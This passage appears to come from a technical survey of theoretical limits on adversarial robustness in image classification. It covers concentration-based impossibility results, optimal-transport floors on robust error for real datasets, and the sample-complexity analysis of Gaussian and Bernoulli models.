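Moving the latent vector by t therefore moves the image by at most Lt. The theorem uses the prediction-change convention.

The proof works in the latent space. Any classifier divides that space into one region per predicted label. If no label covers more than half of the probability, then everything outside a given region has probability at least 1/2, and its expansion reaches most of the region. A latent vector within η/L of another region can change its prediction with an image change of at most η. Adding up over all labels gives

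P(prediction changes within η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L the right side is 0.83. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, which is close to √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2 of a point with a different predicted label. That distance is about 2% of the typical norm, compared with 20% when d = 100.

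The exact form of the bound is stronger. With two equally common predictions, at least 95% of images are within 2L of a change in prediction. The bound strengthens with more classes, covering 68% of images within a distance of L for two classes and 89% for ten. It also extends to attacks that transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images and no class is too large, then for at least 73% of images a single perturbation of size 2L changes both predictions.

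A classifier with zero error does not escape this theorem, though a constant one does.

Shafahi and colleagues also cover perfect classifiers, but under the original-label convention. Images are points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and each class c has a probability density of at most U_c. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random input from the class is already misclassified, or can be misclassified after a move of Euclidean length ε, with probability at least

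1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives π. Suppose two equally likely classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so each has density 2. For ε = 1 the bound is 98.6%. Any classifier assigns at most half of the cube to at least one of the classes, so the classifier's robust risk is at least 49%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust risk of 50%. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, a move of length 1 is an average change of 0.018 per value. Even a learner who knows the true labelling cannot avoid this error, because it comes from the distribution itself.

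The bound depends heavily on the density. Suppose a class instead fills a smaller cube with sides of length 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions its density is about 10¹⁴⁰, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so photographs probably fill a far smaller part of the cube.

The cube theorem is weak when the adversary's limit applies to each pixel separately, as it usually does in image experiments. For example, the correct label might depend only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, while the adversary can change every pixel by up to 0.05. This is the earlier toy problem with irrelevant pixels added, and the best robust risk remains 10% in any number of dimensions.

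| Result | Assumed distribution | Convention | Does zero error escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform on bit strings | Error region | Yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on spheres | Error region | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Error region | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transport inequality | Original label | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth image of a Gaussian | Prediction change | No |
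| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | Original label | No |

### The comparison with human vision

The theorems hold for any way of assigning labels to inputs, including a person's. Schmidt and colleagues therefore argue that Fawzi and colleagues' bound cannot explain why networks fail, since it also applies to people, who easily recognize most of the images that fool current networks. They also object that the bound leaves out training data, and they point to handwritten digits, which have both good generators and fairly successful defences.

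Fawzi and colleagues accepted that their bound applies to people, and concluded that if people are robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. A realistic generator would need either few latent dimensions or abrupt changes, such as a separate function for each class. Their own generators had 100 latent dimensions, which left the bounds loose enough to avoid a contradiction. They acknowledged that human robustness is an assumption open to question, and cautioned that the norm of a perturbation does not measure how visible it is.

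The prediction-change convention makes their conclusion more persuasive. The altered image in their proof is another image that the generator can produce, so it may show a different object. If the classifier is the correct labelling itself and no class is too common, the theorem implies that 83% of images lie within 2L of an image with a different correct label. A person would be right to label those two images differently. The panda photograph is different because its correct label stays the same after the change. If small changes to photographs almost never alter what the photographs show, then 2L cannot be small for photographs, and the theorem does not rule out classifiers that are robust to small changes.

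The objection of Schmidt and colleagues is therefore a valid criticism of the explanation, but it does not refute the theorems. The same reasoning applies to the error-region bounds, because people make mistakes too. If photographs were as concentrated as random bit strings, almost every photograph would be close to one that a person with a 1% error rate misclassifies.

### How much of the measured vulnerability the bounds explain

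Fawzi and colleagues used a trained generator to estimate their bound for CIFAR-10. They found that, for any classifier, perturbations of at most 10% of the typical image norm can change the prediction on at least a quarter of the images. Perturbations of only 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained network, or 0.8% when the attack could use only images that the generator can produce. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%, while perturbations of 0.4% to 1.4% fooled three ordinary networks. The bounds therefore leave most of the measured vulnerability unexplained.

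The bound describes the best possible shape of boundary, so actual classifiers can be much less robust than it allows. Fawzi and colleagues compare a flat boundary in the latent space with a checkerboard with squares of side length 1. In 100 dimensions, a move of 0.05 in the latent space is enough to cross the flat boundary for 4% of points and the checkerboard boundary for at least 99%.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. A classifier whose errors filled that half-space would be about five times as robust at a similar error rate, so no theorem based on the error rate alone can explain why the network's errors are so close. Later studies examined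 this gap more systematically by estimating concentration on real image sets.

Shafahi and colleagues doubt that high dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies both the norm of the image and the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier by b, so the limit on robustness stays the same relative to the norm. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool. CIFAR-10 images were also far easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads their distribution over more of the cube.

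*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of dimension using real photographs and AI-generated images. The team shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 16 networks at each size on each of three datasets. They first checked whether the cube theorem could apply by measuring the volume of a box enclosing each class, using smaller versions of the images and adding altered copies to enlarge the sample. The volumes were so small that the theorem guarantees nothing until the average change is nearly half the full range of a pixel. Successful attacks typically changed pixels by 1% of the range or less.

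Attacks became easier as images got larger. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food photographs. It fell more than twentyfold for AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks.

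A simple construction suggests that the fall in robustness at higher resolution comes from the networks and is largely avoidable. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to the robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an attack on the large image would need at least as much change per pixel as an attack on the small one. For the food photographs, attacks on the robust network trained directly at 256 × 256 needed less than a third as much change per pixel as attacks on the 64 × 64 network. The averaging classifier would lose whatever accuracy depends on fine detail, and its small images would differ slightly from those in the study, which shrank images by another method.

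*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, at any fixed depth and any width. The proof uses concentration on the group of rotations. The result shows that a common design is fragile before training, but it does not limit how robust training can make it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere theorem as a useful abstraction that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

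## How low robust error could go on real data

The geometric theorems assume properties of the distribution, such as concentration or a smooth generator, that may not hold for photographs. A more direct approach is to calculate the lowest robust risk any classifier could have on a set of real images. For two classes, this calculation is exact and fast enough to run on thousands of images.

### Conflicts between examples

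Two examples with different labels conflict if their perturbation sets overlap. The adversary can then turn both into the same input, and any label for that input is wrong for one of them. When the adversary can move inputs by up to ε, two examples conflict if they are at most 2ε apart.

With two classes, these pairwise conflicts are the only obstacle to robustness, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. In this case, each minus input is paired with a plus input, at a cost of 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. Let C be the lowest average cost of any pairing. If the classes are equally likely, then

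adversarial Bayes risk = ½ · (1 − C)

Without conflicts, C is 1 and the risk is 0. If some pairing puts every input into a conflict, C is 0 and no classifier does better than random guessing. In the first toy problem, pairing each x between 0.4 and 0.5 with x + 0.1 puts a fifth of each class into conflicts, so C is 0.8 and the formula gives the same 10% as before.

An example with eight equally likely points on a line shows how the calculation works. The adversary can again move each point by up to 0.05.

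| Label | Positions |
|---|---|
| Minus | 0.10, 0.44, 0.48, 0.80 |
| Plus | 0.52, 0.56, 0.74, 0.88 |

Five pairs of points are close enough to conflict: 0.44 with 0.52, 0.48 with 0.52, 0.48 with 0.56, 0.80 with 0.74, and 0.80 with 0.88. They force fewer than five errors, because a single error at 0.80 resolves two conflicts. We can count the forced errors by finding a matching, which is a set of conflicts that have no point in common. Each conflict in a matching forces a separate error.

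The largest matching has three conflicts: 0.44 with 0.52, 0.48 with 0.56, and 0.80 with 0.74. Starting with the closest pair, 0.48 and 0.52, would leave room for only one more. Since three conflicts can be matched, every classifier makes at least three robust errors. A threshold at 0.5 makes exactly three, on the points at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.80. The formula gives the same result. Three of the four pairs in the best pairing conflict, so C is 1/4 and the risk is 3/8.

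For two classes, the two counts are always equal. This follows from the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory, which states that the largest matching between two groups is the same size as the smallest set of points that touches every conflict. If a classifier gives up on that smallest set, the remaining examples have no conflicts, so it can label all of their perturbation sets correctly. An optimal attack for the adversary is to move both members of each matched pair to a point they can both reach.

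Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of the formula and solve it for several distributions on a line. Suppose one class is spread evenly over 0 to 1 and the other over 0.4 to 0.6. Without an attack, the best classifier picks the second class between 0.4 and 0.6 and has 10% error. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.05, the best classifier widens this interval to 0.35–0.65, and the adversarial Bayes risk is 20%. (The printed theorem for this case omits a factor of ½.)

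Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also derives the adversarial Bayes risk from optimal transport and computes the best attack by matching. He stresses that such bounds, unlike many of the geometric ones, don't depend on the classifier making errors before the attack.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, it also matters whether several perturbation sets share a single point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore list every group of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets have a point in common. Let p be the probability of an example and q the chance that a classifier, possibly a randomized one, labels it correctly under attack. The chances of the different labels at a shared point add up to 1, so the q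 values within a group cannot add up to more than 1. The best robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

maximize the sum of p · q over all examples, with q ≥ 0 and the q values in each group adding up to at most 1

In the earlier example of three inputs at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the best solution sets each q to ½, which gives the same risk of ½ as before. If the adversary can move the inputs by 0.58 of a side instead of half a side, all three can reach the centre, and the risk rises to 2/3.

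The number of groups grows quickly with the perturbation size. For CIFAR-10 and a Euclidean limit of 4 (with colour values scaled from 0 to 1), the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with triples, and it did not finish in a day with groups of four. However, the larger groups hardly affect the result. At a limit of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four, none of which changed it. Leaving out larger groups can only lower the calculated risk, and at the limits used in practice the result was close to a separately computed upper bound.

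### Conflicts in image datasets

These methods give the adversarial Bayes risk of a distribution that produces only the images in a given dataset. This risk is the dataset's floor, the lowest robust error any classifier can have on those images.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated floors on robust error for pairs of classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. For MNIST 3s and 7s, the floor stayed at zero until the adversary could change each pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10 cats and horses, it stayed at zero up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031). For cats and dogs, Pydi and Jog found a floor of zero at limits as high as 40/255 (0.157).

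Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel. Half the smallest distance is the perturbation size at which two images with different labels can first be changed into the same image.

| Dataset | Usual limit | Smallest distance between classes | First conflict |
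|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images, two of them copies of the same image with different labels and the third very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, they removed three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. When two copies of an image have different labels, a classifier can't get both right, even without an attack.

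When the classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the class whose region is nearest is perfectly robust. Moving an input by ε changes its distance to any region by at most ε, so the input stays within ε of its own class and at least ε from every other. This classifier requires knowing the whole region that each class occupies, so it differs from one that picks the label of the nearest training image.

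Euclidean distances are also large compared with the usual limits. Dai and colleagues found that the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranged from 8.2 to 10.9 across classes, while a common limit is 0.5. For MNIST, the average ranged from 4.3 for 1s to 7.1 for 0s. The classes with the most conflicts look alike, such as 4s and 9s, 7s and 9s, or birds and deer.

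### How far trained networks are from the floor

Adversarial training came close to the lower bound on robust error on the easy task of telling MNIST 3s from 7s. Bhagoji and colleagues report that it was effective for perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel. On harder tasks the gap is large. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues misclassified 53% of attacked test images, although the lower bound is zero at the usual perturbation limit.

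Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified models, which come with a proof of robustness for each image counted as correct. The floors on robust error in this comparison are all zero or very close to it.

| Dataset | Euclidean limit | Certified robust error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

The true robust error of these models may be lower, since certification counts an image as an error whenever the proof fails.

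A network's robust error on test images could exceed the floor because of the limited sample, the hypothesis class or imperfect computation. Dai and colleagues ruled out the first by measuring a network's error on the same training images they used to compute the floor. They trained it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size where the floor was near zero, its robust error was still about 60%, barely better than the 67% expected from random guessing. Larger networks helped only at a Euclidean perturbation size of 1, the smallest they tried. Removing the images that even the best classifier would get wrong didn't help either, and at a size of 3 it raised the error from 57% to 64%.

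Bhagoji and colleagues saw a similar failure with two classes. Adversarial training stopped converging when the Euclidean limit on perturbations reached 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart. If conflicts between classes were the main difficulty, training should have failed at a smaller limit on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues constructed networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, so limited network capacity is probably not the whole explanation. Their result suggests a computational limit, where such networks exist but training does not find them. At smaller perturbations, however, the network of Schmidt and colleagues failed only on new images. The main source of error therefore seems to depend on how strong the adversary is.

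### Limits for classifiers that already make errors

Other studies measured how concentrated real image distributions are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, considered all sets of images with probability at least α and looked for the one with the smallest probability after expansion by ε. Under the error-region convention, that smallest probability is the lowest robust risk possible for any classifier with a standard risk of at least α.

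Searching all possible sets is infeasible, so "Empirically Measuring Concentration" searches only simple ones. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, each candidate set is everything outside a union of T boxes. The paper proves that its estimate converges to the true value as T grows, provided the number of images grows fast enough with T.

With a fixed T, the search may miss a set that expands less, so apart from sampling error, the estimate can only overstate the unavoidable robust risk. Even so, in most settings the best trained models had far more robust error than the estimate. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration alone cannot explain the models' vulnerability. They add that a robust error region may exist even if no learning algorithm can find a classifier that has it.

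*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) replaces the boxes with half-spaces. Expanding a half-space produces another half-space, so the expanded set is no harder to measure than the original.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the problem of limited data by studying generated images. They used a separate generator for each class, one of the possibilities that Fawzi and colleagues had left open. If the generator for a class has Lipschitz constant L, and a classifier has standard risk r on that class, then its robust risk on the class is at least

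Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + ε/L)

minus a small allowance for places where the generator is less smooth. With r = 5% and ε = L, this is 26%, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 74%.

They calculated this limit for generators trained on MNIST and ImageNet, then tested robustly trained models on images from the same generators. The models fell far short of the limit. This comparison doesn't depend on a small sample of images, but it applies to real images only as far as the generated images resemble them.

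### What a finite dataset can hide

A dataset's floor tends to be lower than the adversarial Bayes risk of the distribution behind it, and on average it is never higher. On any sample, the floor is at most the robust error of the classifier that is best for the whole distribution. Averaged over all samples, that classifier's error equals the adversarial Bayes risk.

For example, the training points in the first toy problem are 0.1, 0.3, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.9. No two points with different labels are within 0.1 of each other, so these points give a floor of zero, while the true value is 10%.

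Dai and colleagues' results for MNIST 1s, 4s and 7s show the same effect. The full training set has roughly six times as many images as the smaller sample.

| Euclidean limit | Floor with 1,000 images per class | Floor with the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

In high dimensions, the floor can be far too low even for a large sample. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a sphere, and the closest two were 1.25 apart. If a coin toss decided the label of every point on the sphere, no classifier could do better than 50% error on new points, even without an attack. But the floor for these 10,000 points would be zero until the adversary could move them by more than 0.62. Measuring the distance between training and test points would not reveal the problem, because those distances are just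 as large.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove the underlying distributions are separated. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared between the training and test sets. The coin-toss example shows that the absence of such pairs is weak evidence by itself.

Pydi and Jog tried to get a more realistic floor on robust error by adding Gaussian noise to the images. For CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, with attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 3, the floor rose from zero to at least 25%. But the noise was extreme, with a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes. Two Gaussians whose centres are two standard deviations apart overlap enough to cause 16% error without any attack. Much of the 25% therefore probably comes from the noise, and the result is weak evidence about the floor for ordinary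 photographs.

Human vision gives a better reason to believe that the true value is low for photographs at the usual limit. A conflict at 8/255 requires two photographs with different labels that differ by at most 16/255, about 6% of the full range, in every colour value. They would look almost identical, so at least one of the labels would be doubtful. If every conflict involves a doubtful image, a classifier that misclassifies all the doubtful images can still be robust on the rest, so the adversarial Bayes risk is no higher than the share of doubtful images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) relies on human vision in a similar way, treating people's accuracy and stability under small changes as proof that robust classifiers exist.

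### Uncertain labels

How many images are doubtful is partly a question about the people who label them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

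An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone chose the assigned label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone agreed on a different label. For example, if an image's assigned label is cat, and 60% of people call it a cat and 30% a dog, its uncertainty is 0.7.

Zhang and Evans object that concentration estimates ignore labels. In a problem with two Gaussian classes, the error region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one class, well away from the boundary between the classes. Any sensible classifier gets those inputs right and makes its errors near the boundary. Zhang and Evans found that the errors of leading CIFAR-10 models fell on images with much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images.

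They then repeated the concentration estimate, allowing only error regions with about as much label uncertainty as those of current models. For perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel or 0.5 in Euclidean distance, the highest achievable robustness was much lower than the earlier estimates. They suggest that inputs with uncertain labels may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. The new limit applies only to classifiers whose error regions have about as much label uncertainty as those of existing models, so a future classifier with a different pattern of errors could exceed it.

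Uncertain labels also affect the floors calculated from conflicts. If 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, and a randomly chosen person's label counts as correct, every classifier has at least 30% error on that image. A dataset with one label per image omits this disagreement. Dai and colleagues' linear program could account for it by including the image twice, with weight 0.7 for the cat label and 0.3 for the dog label. The copies would conflict at every perturbation size.

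### Perturbation sizes that depend on the input

A high floor may also mean that the chosen ε is too large for the problem. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) measures this with the margin rate, the probability that an input lies within distance r of the best standard classifier's decision boundary. If the margin rate at r is 1%, that classifier's robust risk is at most one percentage point above the adversarial Bayes risk.

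A slightly larger radius can raise the lowest possible robust risk from 0 to 50%. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with the label minus and half are at 0.2 with the label plus. If the adversary can move each input by up to 0.09, a boundary at 0.1 makes no errors. If it can move them by up to 0.11, inputs from both groups can be moved to 0.1, so every classifier has at least 50% robust risk, and always answering minus achieves that minimum.

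A single radius can also be too small for some inputs. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with two pairs of points in a plane. The left pair is at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and the right pair is at heights 0.9 and 2. In each pair, the lower point has one label and the upper point has the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for a radius of 0.1, but it passes closer to the lower right point than it needs to. A boundary that rises toward the right would protect that point much better.

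One proposal is to give each training example its own radius, up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The lower left point would get a radius of 0.1 and the lower right point 0.55. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on data expanded this way provably still learns the correct labels when each input has only one possible label.

Perturbation sets chosen this way never overlap between classes, so the lowest possible robust error on the training data is zero. But a real attacker can exceed these radii, and examples near a boundary get little protection. In the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues measured, apart from the few images they removed, the usual perturbation limits are already less than half the smallest distance between classes, so a fixed radius of that size doesn't cause overlap between classes in the remaining training images either.

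A learner cannot always reach the lowest possible robust error. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of distributions in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy, but a learner may have too little data to find the robust classifier.

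## Two Gaussian classes: when robustness needs more samples

The CIFAR-10 network trained by Schmidt and colleagues had 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on attacked training images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it had learned to recognize the objects, but its robustness generalized much less well to new images. On MNIST, the same training method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images.

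They conjectured that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small. To study this, they chose a problem simple enough that they could calculate how well any algorithm can do with a given number of examples.

### The Gaussian model

Let θ be a vector of d numbers, the centre of the plus class. The centre of the minus class is −θ. To produce an example, the model picks a label y of +1 or −1 with equal probability and sets

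x = yθ + σg

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The adversary can change each coordinate of x by up to ε. The learner may know everything about the model except θ.

A linear classifier with weights w gives each input the score w·x, the weighted sum of its coordinates, and answers plus if the score is positive. The adversary can shift this score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, then

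standard risk = Φ( −(w·θ) / (σ‖w‖) )

robust risk = Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖) )

Schmidt and colleagues consider centres of length about √d and noise σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). They prove three things, with c standing for a constant that differs from line to line:

- One example is enough to bring standard risk down to 1% with high probability. The learner just uses w = yx.
- To bring robust risk down to 1%, it is enough to average n examples, each multiplied by its label, with n at least c·ε²√d. This holds for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
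- Suppose the coordinates of θ are themselves standard normal and σ equals c·d^(1/4). Then every learning algorithm with at most c·ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust risk of 1/2, so an algorithm with that few examples does little better than one that ignores them. For a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

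The constants in the proofs are far from tight. With the largest σ and ε that the proof of the second result allows (d^(1/4)/32 and 1/4), the third result rules out robust learning from a single example only once d reaches about 16 trillion. A calculation with specific numbers shows that robust learning needs more samples even in far fewer dimensions.

### A case in 10,000 dimensions

Let d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.8, and let the coordinates of θ be standard normal. The centre θ then has length about 100, while the noise in each input has length about 600.

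A learner with one example uses w = yx, which is mostly noise. It still classifies well without an adversary because the score sums a slight agreement over 10,000 coordinates. A new example from the plus class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,650. Its score falls below zero only if noise lowers it by more than 2.74 standard deviations, so the standard risk is about 0.3%.

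The adversary can shift this score by 0.8‖w‖₁, or about 38,800, which is far more than its average of 10,000. The attack therefore raises the classifier's error rate from 0.3% to nearly 100%.

The distribution itself allows much better robustness. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, a plus example would again score about 10,000, but with a standard deviation of only 600. The adversary could shift the score by about 6,400. The remaining 3,600 is six standard deviations, so the robust risk would be below one in a billion.

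The best weights for a known θ lower the robust risk further, to below one in a quadrillion. They leave out every coordinate of θ smaller than 0.8, since the adversary can erase those, and reduce the others by 0.8.

### One shift that defeats every algorithm

The lower bound concerns what the sample reveals about θ. Before seeing any data, the learner's distribution for θ is a standard Gaussian centred at zero. Let z be the average of the n examples, each multiplied by its label. After seeing them, the learner's distribution for θ is a Gaussian centred at

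m = n/(σ² + n) · z

This distribution is called the posterior, and m is the posterior mean. From the learner's point of view, a new plus example comes from a Gaussian centred at m, and a new minus example comes from one centred at −m with the same spread.

Suppose every coordinate of m is at most ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract m from every plus example and add it to every minus example. Both classes then follow the same Gaussian centred at zero, so no rule based on the sample can distinguish them, and the expected robust risk is at least 1/2.

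It remains to find how often m is small enough. Over random centres and samples, each coordinate of m is normal with mean 0 and variance n/(σ² + n). If v is a vector of d standard normal numbers, every algorithm therefore has an expected robust risk of at least

½ · P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · (largest absolute coordinate of v) ≤ ε ]

Schmidt and colleagues derive their simpler bound from this sharper theorem. In the worked case with n = 1, the coordinates of m have a standard deviation of 0.164, and the largest of the 10,000 is typically around 0.65. All of them stay within 0.8 with probability 98.9%, so any algorithm that sees one example has an expected robust risk of at least 0.494.

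The expectation averages over possible centres as well as samples. An algorithm that always guesses the same θ does very well if that guess is right, but fails for nearly all other centres.

### How this impossibility differs from the population-level ones

The adversary in this proof adds the same shift to every input in a class. The shift depends on the training sample but not on the algorithm or the classifier, so it transfers between all classifiers trained on that sample. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the argument also applies if the adversary shifts the class centres before the test instead of altering inputs one by one.

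The shift resembles the α-effective attack in the theorem of Papernot and colleagues, where one altered test distribution raises the loss of an entire hypothesis class, but it is not α-effective against linear classifiers. It moves the true class centres to θ − m and its mirror image. In the worked case with one example, θ − m has a length of about 98.6, compared with 100 for θ, so a linear classifier with weights θ − m would make almost no errors on the shifted inputs.

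The shift removes the part of the difference between the classes that the learner has discovered. The learner cannot use the rest, because the sample contains no information about its direction. As the sample grows, m approaches θ, and the coordinates of m become too large for the shift to cancel. The impossibility then disappears, unlike the population-level ones.

### How quickly it disappears

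With two examples, the lower bound falls from 0.494 to about 0.004, since at least one of the 10,000 coordinates of m nearly always exceeds 0.8. Robust learning is still hard, because typically about five coordinates exceed 0.8, and only by a little, so the adversary can still cancel almost all of m.

Bhagoji and colleagues close this gap by deriving the lowest expected robust risk for every n. Their calculation lets the adversary cancel as much of m as possible and then counts how often the noise hides what is left. The best learner sets the weights equal to the leftover part: it drops the coordinates of m below ε and reduces the rest by ε. (Their printed formula omits the learner's remaining uncertainty about the centre, which makes no difference to the rounded figures below.)

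| Examples | Robust risk with the plain average as weights | Lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues | Lowest possible robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100% | 49.4% | almost 50% |
| 2 | about 100% | 0.4% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0% | 11% |
| 18 | 85% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 49% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 56 | 0.9% | 0% | below 0.0001% |

The best algorithm needs 18 examples to get below 1% robust risk and the plain average needs 56, while ordinary learning needs only one. Robustness therefore requires more examples here, but a poor choice of algorithm can triple the number.

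With 18 examples, the plain average has a robust risk of 85%, while the better rule has a risk of 0.9%, even though both learners have the same data and choose from the same class of linear classifiers. The better rule uses only about a sixth of the 10,000 coordinates. The plain average puts weight on all of them, so the adversary can affect its output through more coordinates. An experimenter who tried only the plain average would wrongly attribute nearly all of the 85% to the small sample.

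### Binary features and the value of rounding

How many more samples robustness needs depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. They had MNIST in mind, where most pixels are almost fully black or white. The plus class has a hidden pattern θ of +1s and −1s, and the minus class has the opposite pattern, −θ. Each coordinate of an example matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others.

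Without an adversary, this problem is as easy as the Gaussian one. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is enough for a standard risk of 1%. Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so that each coordinate agrees with the pattern 60% of the time. With one example as the weights, a new example from the plus class scores 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. Fewer than one input in 10,000 gets the wrong label.

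Linear classifiers again need more examples to be robust. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can shift the score by 1,000, so the classifier trained on one example fails on practically every input. A classifier with the true pattern as its weights would score 2,000 on average and still be correct under the same attack. Averaging about ten examples brings robust risk below 1%. In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear learner's expected robust risk stays near 1/2 until the number of examples reaches about ε²d, up to a constant and a logarithm. When ε and τ are both of order d^(−1/4), that number is again about √d.

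At larger perturbations, where ε exceeds 3τ (0.3 in this example), every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6, even one that uses the true pattern. This error comes from restricting the hypothesis class to linear classifiers, so more data cannot remove it.

The learner can solve both problems by rounding each coordinate before applying the linear classifier, to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. If ε is less than 1, the adversary cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Robust risk then equals standard risk, and one example is again enough. No such step exists in the Gaussian model, because the coordinates can take any value and rounding cannot recover the original.

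The two models therefore need about the same number of examples for ordinary learning but very different numbers for robust learning. How easily a network learns to classify a dataset is a weak predictor of how many examples it needs to become robust.

### Training on part of a dataset

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on sample size for real images. They trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. SVHN was the most useful of the three because it has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers.

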